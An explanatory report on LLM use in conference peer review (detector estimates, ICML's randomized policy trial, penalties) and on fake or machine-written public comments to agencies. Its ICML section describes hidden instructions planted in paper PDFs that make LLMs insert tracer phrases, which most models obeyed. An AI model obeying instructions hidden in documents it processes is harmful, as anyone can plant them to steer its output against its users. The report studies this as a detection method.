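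Pangram sells AI detectors and benefits from alarming results, so its detector's false positive rate matters. To measure it, the company ran the same detector on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. The detector wrongly classed about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, but none as fully AI-written. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of ICLR reviews that year as 13,161. With no errors in a sample of that size, the true rate of human reviews classed as fully AI-written is probably below 1 in 4,400, which would mean at most 17 false positives among the 75,800 reviews of 2026.

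The control can't show whether the detector distinguishes fully generated reviews from heavily edited ones, because no reviewer in 2022 had ChatGPT to edit with. A reviewer might read a paper closely, type rough notes and have an LLM turn them into a report. If Pangram classed such reports as fully AI-written, the 21% would include some reports by careful reviewers.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) includes a small check of 58 reviews that authors had publicly accused of being AI-written. Pangram classed 86% as fully AI-written and 3% as fully human. This is weaker support than it looks because some authors may have used a detector before making the accusation.

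Earlier estimates were lower, but they measured different things.

| Reviews | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Four venues, including ICLR 2024 | 6.5–16.9% | Share of text that an LLM may have substantially modified |
| ICLR 2024 | At least 15.8% | Reviews written with AI assistance |
| ICLR 2025 | 26.7% | Reviews in which LLM text makes up an estimated 15% or more |
| ICLR 2026 | 21% | Fully AI-written reviews |
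| ICLR 2026 | Over 50% | Reviews with any AI involvement |

The estimate in the first row is based on word frequencies and comes from earlier work cited in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026). LLMs use some words more often than people do, so a statistician can estimate what mixture of the two vocabularies best fits a batch of text. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used the same method for ICLR 2025 and found that LLM use in reviews had almost doubled in a year.

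Russo Latona and colleagues got the 15.8% by running the detector GPTZero on the 28,028 reviews from 2024. It flagged 4,887, and they subtracted the number of false positives they expected based on earlier years, which left 4,428. They call this a lower bound because they didn't correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed.

### What ICLR did about it

ICLR already required reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM and held them responsible for what they posted. In its first response to the complaints, ICLR said it would use detectors only to pick out reviews for area chairs to check. It also warned that people who posted very poor reviews could have their own submissions rejected.

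ICLR (2026) later reported that it ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written. Area chairs could consider the flag when judging a review's quality, and reviewers who repeatedly write low-quality reviews will lose their place in the pool. The account doesn't give the number of flagged reviews or excluded reviewers. It also doesn't mention rejecting a reviewer's paper over a careless review, although ICLR did reject papers that cited nonexistent publications. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, was stricter and rejected papers linked to reviewers who had broken its LLM rules (ICML, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026).

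ICLR was cautious because it didn't want to punish reviewers who had used an LLM for the writing but whose judgments were sound, and a detector can't distinguish them from reviewers who also had it form their judgments. Banning AI avoids this problem, and bans are more common in medicine. Fichtl and colleagues found that 28 of 48 leading medical journals prohibit reviewers from using AI, compared with 13 of 63 AI conferences.

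### Higher scores and more acceptances

Russo Latona and colleagues also tested whether AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 were more generous. They compared reviews of the same paper, so differences in quality between papers couldn't affect the result. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were on average 0.14 points higher than in human ones, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

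To study acceptance, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review to a similar paper with only human reviews. Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews and the same scores on all but one review. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, repeat the first figure as a "3.1% increase", which makes it sound smaller than it is, because for a paper with a 30% chance of acceptance, 3.1 percentage points is a relative increase of about 10%.

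A difference of 0.14 points on one review may seem too small to matter so much, but ICLR's decisions depend heavily on the mean score. In a regression by Sharma and colleagues on the 2024 and 2025 conferences, the logarithm of a paper's odds of acceptance rose by 3.33 for each extra point on its mean. With 3.8 reviews per paper, the expected effect is:

- 0.14 ÷ 3.8 = 0.037 points on the mean score
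- e^(3.33 × 0.037) = 1.13, or 13% higher odds of acceptance

Russo Latona and colleagues measured 13.8%, so the two findings fit together well.

Neither finding shows that AI caused the higher scores, because reviewers chose whether to use it. Those who did may have been more lenient anyway, perhaps because they knew less about the topic. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that LLM text was more common in reviews whose writers reported lower confidence. ICML avoided this problem by running a randomized trial. Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that allowing some reviewers limited LLM use had almost no effect on scores or decisions.

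In Pangram's data for 2026, reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores. Emi concludes that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers, since using it only to reword an opinion should leave the score unchanged. But here again, the difference could arise because lenient reviewers were more likely to use AI.

### Leniency toward weak papers

If LLMs also write some of the papers, AI-assisted reviewers might favor them. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. At first, the effect seemed strong at ICLR, where AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

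Most of the gap disappeared in comparisons between reviews of the same paper. AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.24 points higher for human-written papers and 0.34 points higher for AI-assisted ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.058). The study attributes the original gap to paper quality. More of the AI-assisted papers were weak, and AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher to papers that another human reviewer had scored 3 or below, but were about equally strict with good papers.

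Leniency toward weak papers can look like favoritism toward AI-assisted ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI-assisted reviewers add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 30% of human-written papers and 60% of AI-assisted papers are weak, human-written papers gain an average of 0.15 points and AI-assisted papers gain 0.30, even though the reviewers ignore whether a paper was written with AI help.

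The evidence against favoritism is still limited. When Sharma and colleagues divided the papers by quality, each middle group had only 65 or 66 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a moderate preference.

They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, review papers with no human involved. It gave almost every paper a 6 or 7. Its scores for human-written ICLR papers were 1.6 points above those of human reviewers, compared with a gap of 0.24 points for AI-assisted reviews. Reviewers who used LLMs in those years therefore seem to have set most scores themselves or corrected the model's.

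Area chairs could discount an overly generous review, but many use LLMs too. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial LLM use in up to 49% of ICLR's 2025 metareviews. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, those with an AI-assisted metareview had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. But when GPT-4o wrote the metareviews alone, it accepted only 19% of a sample of papers, compared with 47% for the real area chairs. This suggests that area chairs weren't simply copying the model's decision.

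### Can newer models judge papers?

Tests of newer models are more favorable to AI. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review 300 papers from ICLR 2026. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third chosen for talks, an honor for the best work. The table gives median scores.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
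|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, but not talks from posters. The human scores had an advantage because area chairs had read the human reviews before making their decisions.

How closely AI scores track human scores depends on the model. On 50 other ICLR 2026 papers, Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.62 with the human average, while those of two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, showed almost no correlation. GPT-5 scored papers more generously than people did, averaging 6.8 against 4.3. Its reviews were about 3,400 words long and raised a median of 36 concerns, compared with 450 words and 11 concerns for human reviews. It covered more of the human reviewers' criticisms than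 another human did, mostly because its reviews were longer.

LLMs also assess papers differently from people. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's reviews focused more on empirical rigor and technical detail, while human reviews more often discussed novelty and clarity. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review with GPT-5.5 and two other models as reviewers. Papers about risks and failures scored 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than other papers that human reviewers had rated equally.

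The same simulation produced the clearest sign that LLM reviewers prefer AI writing. Li and colleagues had LLMs write papers on the same topics as 100 real ICLR submissions. To save money, the researchers had the LLMs predict the experimental results instead of running the experiments. The LLM reviewers still scored these papers 0.14 to 0.33 points above the real ones. People who compared 15 pairs without knowing who had written them preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the LLM paper 33%. The researchers had chosen the pairs in which the LLM reviewers favored the LLM paper most, so people and models probably disagree less on a typical pair.

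Human reviewers may reward polish too. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) analyzes 150,634 ICLR reviews and finds that reviewers who give a paper a higher presentation score also tend to give it a higher overall rating, even when their soundness and contribution scores are the same. This may be because reviewers who like a paper score it higher on everything. But if polish does help, LLMs now let any author polish a paper with little effort.

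As feedback for authors and editors, AI reviews can be very good. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared them with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors considered unusually good, and the AI reviews did better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors who compared the two without knowing which was which also usually preferred the AI reviews. King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 *BMJ Open* articles, while in the other, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

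AAAI, a general AI conference, added one clearly labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review in 2026. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents preferred these reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions. But they also said the AI reviews were too long, were poor at separating serious problems from minor ones, and made errors reading equations and tables.

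### Four reviews, one opinion

A reviewer who pastes in an AI review gives the conference little that it couldn't generate itself for about 16 cents, however good AI reviews become. The conference asks several people to review each paper because their mistakes partly cancel out, but the mistakes cancel out less if the reviewers all consult the same model.

If any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of r, then n reviews are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

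n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Four reviews with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 independent reviews. The 0.5 is a guess, but *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* finds that AI reviews resemble one another. It also compares how well human and AI review scores predict decisions at ICLR 2026. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 80% of the time in human reviews and 75% of the time in AI reviews. Part of the gap may be because ICLR told area chairs which reviews its detectors had flagged as AI-written, and some area chairs probably gave those less weight.

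An area chair who knows that an LLM wrote a review, as at AAAI, can treat it as one opinion. If four reviewers hide their use of the same model, the area chair may mistake one repeated opinion for a consensus.

### A trial of AI feedback to reviewers

An LLM can also comment on a review and leave the judgment to the reviewer. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of this approach, covering 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025. About an hour after a reviewer in the feedback group posted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 privately suggested ways to make vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages that might answer the reviewer's questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. It wasn't given the scores and didn't propose new criticisms. Each review cost around 50 cents to process.

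Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The 26.6% leaves out about 3,500 reviews chosen for feedback that got none, mostly because they were already good, so the comparison slightly overstates the effect of the feedback. Even if none of those were revised, the rate for all the chosen reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group.

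Two researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The writers of these reviews had adopted most of the suggestions, so the typical improvement across the whole feedback group was smaller. Reviews in that group grew by only 14 words more than those in the control group.

The feedback had no significant effect on average scores. Of the papers with at least one review in the feedback group, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the others. Given the number of papers, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.8 points, so the trial can't rule out an effect on acceptance as large as the 3.1 points that Russo Latona and colleagues found.

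### Too many papers

Authors who get a poor review may blame AI when the reviewer was overworked or inexperienced. Submissions to ICLR almost quadrupled, from 4,955 in 2023 to 19,525 in 2026. The 2026 conference needed 18,054 reviewers, who wrote an average of 4.2 reviews each.

Recruiting more reviewers reduces each reviewer's workload but brings in newcomers. Verma (*Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, 2026) reports that submissions to AAAI roughly doubled in a year, to nearly 29,000, while its program committee tripled to 28,000. Each member therefore had fewer papers on average, but at least two-thirds of the members hadn't served the year before.

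Peer review was unreliable long before ChatGPT. In 2014, NeurIPS sent some papers to two independent committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Growth in submissions may have made this worse, and LLMs may be adding to that growth by making papers quicker to write. Growth can't directly explain why AI-assisted reviews give higher scores than human reviews of the same paper in the same year, but it could contribute indirectly if overloaded reviewers are both more lenient and more likely to use an LLM.

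If workload is the main cause, banning AI would not produce careful reviews. Russo Latona and colleagues suggest that long, fluent AI reviews may have replaced short ones by reviewers who had never engaged with the paper. Submitting authors would then be no worse off, but area chairs would find careless reviews harder to spot. Conferences routinely flag very short reviews as a sign of low effort, and an LLM can make a careless review as long as a careful one.

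## A conference that tested and policed AI use by its reviewers

In 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned its reviewers from using LLMs. For its 2026 conference, which received 24,661 papers, it let authors and reviewers choose between a ban and limited use. It also ran a randomized experiment to compare the two policies. It rejected 497 papers because one of their authors had broken the ban while reviewing.

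### The two policies

Under the no-LLM policy, reviewers could not use an LLM at any stage, except inadvertently through tools such as web search and grammar checkers. Under the limited-use policy, they could use one to understand the paper and related work, and to polish text they had written themselves. They could not ask it for a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors or a draft review. ICML held reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews under both policies.

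The organizers offered two policies because reviewers disagreed about LLMs. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which about 40% of past reviewers strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, so these shares are rough. About 40% also said that a ban on LLM help with writing would hamper them. Allowing that help made enforcement harder, because detectors can't always distinguish a polished review from a forbidden AI draft.

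Authors required the no-LLM policy for 7,041 main-track papers (29%) and allowed either that policy or limited LLM use for the other 16,877. Among the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16% preferred the no-LLM policy, 34% preferred limited use and half accepted either. Papers that required the no-LLM policy went only to reviewers who had to follow it, while the other papers could go to reviewers under either policy. Authors who required it for their own paper also had to be willing to review without an LLM. ICML did not impose the no-LLM policy on anyone who had asked for limited use.

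Area chairs rated reviews without being told which reviewers were allowed to use an LLM. Mao (2026), in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, found this confusing, but it helped the experiment.

### The randomized experiment

Dudík, one of ICML's four program chairs, published the results in September 2026 with ten co-authors, several of whom had also helped run the conference. The experiment randomized papers and reviewers separately.

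For the first comparison, ICML took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either policy, randomly moved 1,686 to the no-LLM policy, and left the other 15,191 under the limited-use policy. For the second, it took 1,920 reviewers who accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use. It randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the no-LLM policy and 912 to the limited-use policy. The second analysis used the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, so it compared reviews of the same paper.

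The table shows the difference the limited-use policy made, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The first three intervals in the middle column are calculated from the published averages, spreads and test results.

| Outcome | Papers randomized | Reviewers randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, percentage points | −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.7) | Not applicable |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | +0.01 (−0.02 to 0.05) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.07) |
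| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.07) |
| Length, characters | +250 (204 to 296) | +199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chair's quality rating, from −2.5 to 2.5 | +0.08 (0.05 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.10) |

Reviews were 5.5 to 7% longer under the limited-use policy, and little else changed. ICML accepted 26.5% of the papers that stayed under that policy and 27.0% of those moved to a different one.

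The small gain in quality ratings in the first comparison may only reflect the length of the reviews. Ratings were 0.20 higher for each extra 1,000 characters, so an extra 250 characters would account for 0.05 of the 0.08 gain. Dudík also cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

The near-zero results don't prove that LLMs leave scores unchanged, because the policy only partly changed how many reviewers used them. Pangram, the detector behind the ICLR scan, classed 59% of sampled reviews of the moved papers as human-written, compared with 37% for papers under the limited-use policy. The policy therefore changed AI involvement in only about 22 reviews out of 100. If it affected scores only through those reviews, the top of the interval for scores implies an effect per AI-assisted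 review of:

0.05 ÷ 0.22 = 0.23 points

Russo Latona and colleagues found a difference of 0.14 points on ICLR 2024's scale of 1 to 10. This is equivalent to about 0.08 points on ICML's shorter scale, which is too small for the trial to rule out.

The acceptance rates are more informative. ICML papers averaged 3.8 reviews, so the limited-use policy added about 0.8 AI-assisted reviews per paper. If each of those reviews had raised the chance of acceptance by the 3.1 percentage points that Russo Latona and colleagues found, the acceptance rate would have been about 2.5 points higher. That increase is outside the trial's interval, which suggests that part of the ICLR difference arose because lenient reviewers were more likely to use AI. But the estimate of AI involvement comes from a few hundred reviews, and ICML barred reviewers from having an LLM judge the paper.

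### How many reviewers followed the rules

Many reviewers broke the ban. Pangram classed as human-written only 48% (95% interval 44 to 53%) of reviews by people ICML had randomly assigned to the no-LLM policy, compared with 35% (31 to 40%) for the limited-use group. Some of the AI text may have come from grammar checkers, which the ban allowed.

An anonymous survey in July 2026 also found widespread violations. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the no-LLM policy, 165 (22.5%, margin of error 3 points) reported using an LLM anyway. Of the 425 under the limited-use policy, 36.5% (margin of error about 5 points) reported at least one forbidden use. For example, 16% had an LLM draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% used one to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses.

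The true rates may be higher. Fewer than one in ten eligible people completed the survey, and the organizers excluded reviewers they had already caught. Winners of ICML's top reviewing award were overrepresented, though correcting for that barely changed the results. People who ignore a ban may also be less willing to answer questions about it. Those who admitted doubtful use often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about what the rules allowed.

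### Two phrases out of 170,000

To enforce the ban, ICML hid text in the PDF of each paper it sent to reviewers, instructing any LLM that processed the file to include two particular phrases in the review. A person reading the PDF would not normally see this text. ICML drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and searched the reviews for them. A person then checked every match, in case a reviewer had only remarked on the hidden text.

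The method builds on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Nihar Shah, who co-wrote the paper, was ICML's scientific integrity chair.

A reviewer who never touched an LLM could use both phrases by coincidence, but this is extremely unlikely. Suppose that an ordinary review happens to contain eight phrases from the list:

- The list has 170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2, or about 14.4 billion, possible pairs.
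- The eight phrases in the review form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs.
- The chance that ICML drew one of those 28 pairs for that paper is about 1 in 500 million.
- Across roughly 53,000 reviews under the no-LLM policy, the chance of even one false match is about 1 in 10,000.

The eight is a guess, but ICML calculated the same overall chance, 0.0001. With one phrase per paper instead of two, the same assumption would give 53,000 × 8 ÷ 170,000, or about 2.5 false matches.

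This calculation doesn't require assumptions about human writing style, unlike the error rate of an ordinary AI detector. As Rao and colleagues point out, a detector that looks for typical LLM wording can repeatedly and wrongly flag a person who happens to write that way. ICML's phrases were random, so a reviewer's usual style could not systematically match them.

The check found violations in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, or 1.5% of the reviews under the no-LLM policy. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews, because the check had flagged more than half of the reviews each had written.

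ICML required authors, with some exceptions, to nominate one author of each paper as a "reciprocal" reviewer of other submissions. If that person broke the ban, ICML rejected the paper. It rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of all submissions, because of violations by 398 reviewers. ICML let authors use AI to write their papers, so the penalty was only for how the nominated author had reviewed. At the conference's overall acceptance rate of 27%, about 130 of the 497 would otherwise have been accepted.

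ICML acknowledges that the check may catch only the most careless use, such as giving the PDF to an LLM and pasting its answer into the review form. The technique was also publicly known for almost the whole review period. About 11,000 reviewers were under the no-LLM policy. If 22.5% of those the check did not flag had used an LLM, as the survey suggests, the check caught only about one in six violators.

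Most of the reviewers caught probably had not used an LLM this carelessly for all their reviews. In ICML's tests, most LLMs followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. If a reviewer pasted in five LLM-written reviews, a rate of 80% would mean a 94% chance that the check flagged at least three. But only 51 of the 506 reviewers caught had more than half of their reviews flagged. The others probably used an LLM for one or two papers, or edited most of what it wrote.

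The same check flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the limited-use policy, but ICML did not punish anyone for them. Reviewers under that policy were allowed to give the paper to an LLM, and the phrases could not show whether the LLM had polished a review or written it.

### Was it fair?

The hidden instructions drew the strongest criticism when NeurIPS adopted a similar method later in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), computer scientist Sören Auer objects to a trap that "presumes bad faith" and argues that it damages the relationship peer review depends on. Shah replies that researchers overwhelmingly supported the ICML check because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without any effort.

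ICML had warned its reviewers that it might check their use of LLMs. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the conference said hidden prompts were acceptable for detecting LLM use by reviewers, but not for obtaining favorable reviews. Before the 2026 reviews, Agarwal and colleagues announced that they planned to use automated detection tools. The review form also made reviewers affirm that they had followed their assigned policy and acknowledge that violating it could get their own papers rejected. Reviewers had not agreed to the particular detection method, but ICML did not deceive them about the rule or the penalty.

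However, the secrecy put innocent authors at risk. ICML forbids authors to plant instructions for LLMs in their papers, so a reviewer who found the hidden text could easily blame them. One reviewer wrote on Reddit's machine-learning forum that they nearly reported the first paper, but then guessed that the text was a compliance check because it appeared in every paper they were assigned. At NeurIPS, Auer rejected a paper over the hidden text, then reversed the decision after finding the same thing in a second paper. Two days after reviewing began, ICML added a note to its instructions that it would not penalize papers for prompts that only detect LLM use. NeurIPS organizers told reviewers who asked about the text not to hold it against the authors. Neither response helps if a reviewer lowers a score because of the text without telling anyone why.

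The penalty for co-authors is harder to defend. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer's violation can lead to the rejection of every submission that lists them as an author. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, justifies reciprocal reviewing by arguing that authors who benefit from reviews should provide them in return. It also urges group leaders to work closely with their co-authors, because a paper that abuses the review system can lead to the rejection of the leaders' other submissions, even if the leaders did not know about the abuse.

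This reasoning works better for misconduct in a paper, because co-authors can read the paper before they submit it. Reviews are confidential, so a student whose supervisor reviews for the conference has no proper way to check that the supervisor is following the rules. The group penalty gives the reviewer a stronger reason to comply, but it also punishes people who could not have prevented the violation.

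Others object that the check did not address the workload behind many violations. Submissions to ICML almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2026. The conference aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers and did not allow anyone to take a smaller load. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that reviewers get too much of the blame for peer review's problems "because they are the visible point of failure."

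ICML tried to discourage excess submissions by threatening to reject groups of near-duplicate papers, and to reward good reviewing by promising free registration to the top quarter of reviewers. But rejecting reviewers' own papers created more work in the short term. Area chairs sometimes had to replace deleted reviews, and ICML warned that reviewers whose papers had been rejected might stop responding.

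The penalties could also discourage people from agreeing to review without LLMs. Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* quotes a critic who expects reviewers to avoid the no-LLM option in future. ICML checked only reviewers who had chosen that option for punishable violations, so someone who wants to use an LLM secretly would be safer under the limited-use policy. If many reviewers switched, fewer would be available to authors who want human-only reviews.

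### What other conferences and journals can learn

The experiment shows that, at one conference in early 2026, allowing limited LLM use made little difference to average scores or decisions. It does not show what would happen if a conference let LLMs judge papers. The results apply most directly to authors who allowed LLM use and reviewers who accepted either policy. People with stronger views, or reviewers in fields where LLMs are less common, might respond differently.

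Reviewers at other conferences may break a ban on LLMs even if they agreed to it. ICML let reviewers choose their policy, reminded them of it on every assigned paper and threatened penalties against their own submissions, yet many who had agreed not to use LLMs still did. A conference that banned LLMs for everyone might have more violations, since the ban would also cover the reviewers who most wanted to use them.

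The false-match calculation applies to any conference or journal that can insert random phrases into its own copies of the papers. The method may catch a different share of violations elsewhere, because that share depends on LLMs following the hidden instructions and on reviewers using the output without much care. Some survey respondents already considered the technique obsolete.

Journals would also need a different penalty. ICML could threaten reviewers' own submissions because it required authors to review in the same round, but a journal's referees often have no paper under consideration there. Consumer review sites can't easily copy even the detection method, because shoppers don't need a document from the site to write a review.

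## Cases of fake and AI-written comments to government agencies

Unlike ICML, which could punish its reviewers because it knew who they were, an agency that asks the public about a proposed rule usually knows only the names that commenters type into a form. Organizers of mass campaigns exploited this lack of verification before LLMs could write usable letters, often by attaching real people's names to comments they had never seen. Since 2025, agency staff and reporters have found more comments whose supposed authors deny sending them, but nobody has proved that AI wrote those comments.

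### When the number of comments matters

A federal agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments for a set period, often 30 or 60 days. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court said that an agency needs to answer only significant comments, meaning those that raise a relevant point and would require a change in the rule if the agency adopted them. A letter that says only "I oppose this rule" doesn't meet that standard, no matter how many copies the agency receives.

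A large volume of comments can sway officials, even though comment periods are "not a plebiscite", as a commentator quoted in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* puts it. A large total attracts press coverage and gives politicians a number to cite. Volume probably matters most on local boards, where some members hold elected office and most proposals draw few comments.

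Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the comments published on Regulations.gov, the website that over 200 federal agencies use. The average rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. The growth came from a small number of dockets that drew very large organized responses. Such dockets became more common, though the total number of dockets didn't grow to match. The second period includes almost seven years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain all of the growth.

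### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake.

Over 8.5 million of the fakes came from a campaign that broadband companies funded to show public support for repeal. Its contractors were supposed to recruit people to sign comments, for example by offering gift cards or entry in a prize draw. Most instead faked people's consent and submitted comments in their names. The office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but said they had ignored warning signs.

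A 19-year-old college student used a program to submit over 7 million more comments, in favor of net neutrality, under made-up names. Only the industry campaign falsely attributed its comments to real people.

None of this required an LLM. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, found in 2017 that about 1.3 million of the comments for repeal shared one structure, with interchangeable phrases in each position. The industry campaign spent $4.2 million on its comments:

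$4,200,000 ÷ 8,500,000 = about $0.49 per comment

Very little of that money can have paid for writing, since the text came from a few templates. It was meant to pay for finding people willing to sign, and the contractors cheated on that part. An LLM could have made each letter different for less than a cent, but the contractors would still have needed people's consent.

Three of the contractors agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4 million, and three others agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000. The 2023 penalties came more than five years after the FCC voted for repeal, and Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) dismisses them as too small. The FCC's majority had favored repeal before the comment period opened, so the fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome.

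### A test with machine-written comments

In 2019, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, showed that software could write public comments that were not copies of one another. Idaho had asked the federal government for a waiver to change its Medicaid program, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes, and the government was taking public comments on the request. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes how Weiss's program used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments and submitted them over four days. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments on the waiver. Weiss later withdrew them so that they wouldn't affect the decision.

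Weiss then asked 108 people on an online work platform to tell the machine-written comments from the others. Even after practicing on easier examples, they were right only 49.6% of the time. People did about as badly with o1's product reviews in Meng and colleagues' experiment, so even a model as weak as GPT-2 was good enough to pass as human in short comments on a familiar subject.

The readers saw only the text. Agency staff could also have checked when the comments arrived and from which internet addresses, and they might have noticed that a thousand came in four days. But some of Weiss's comments described personal experience with Medicaid. Such accounts could mislead even an agency that ignores the number of comments and weighs only their content, because the agency may have no other evidence of how a program affects the people in it.

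### The South Coast air district

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on a proposal for fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and sales targets for electric ones. The agency's proposals usually get fewer than ten comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition, thousands of which may have been fake. The board rejected the proposal 7–5.

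Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer the newspaper's question about who paid for the campaign.

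The agency's staff noticed some odd messages. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address. That could be a sign of impersonation, but a platform that sends letters for willing supporters might also send them from one address.

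Staff then contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about it. The denials are good evidence that some comments were falsely attributed, but five replies are too few to estimate how many. Even if the five were a random sample of everyone named, the share of comments falsely attributed could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

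The people who replied probably weren't a random sample. Someone whose name has been misused has more reason to reply than someone who sent a comment and forgot about it, which would make the fraud look more common than it was. Invented people can't reply, which would make it look rarer. A hundred replies would narrow the margin of error to about 10 percentage points, but at the same response rate the agency would need to contact about 3,400 people.

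CiviClick says it reached over half a million people from a database of advocates. If so, at most one in 25 of them sent the 20,000 messages. The company's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that it hadn't used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules doubts his denial. The agency examined the emails' language and technical data. It did not definitively conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Headlines that call the comments AI-generated therefore go beyond the evidence.

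It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, a consultant with a commercial reason to take credit, said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". The board faced other pressure too, from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor who had threatened to sue. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a modest influence could have mattered.

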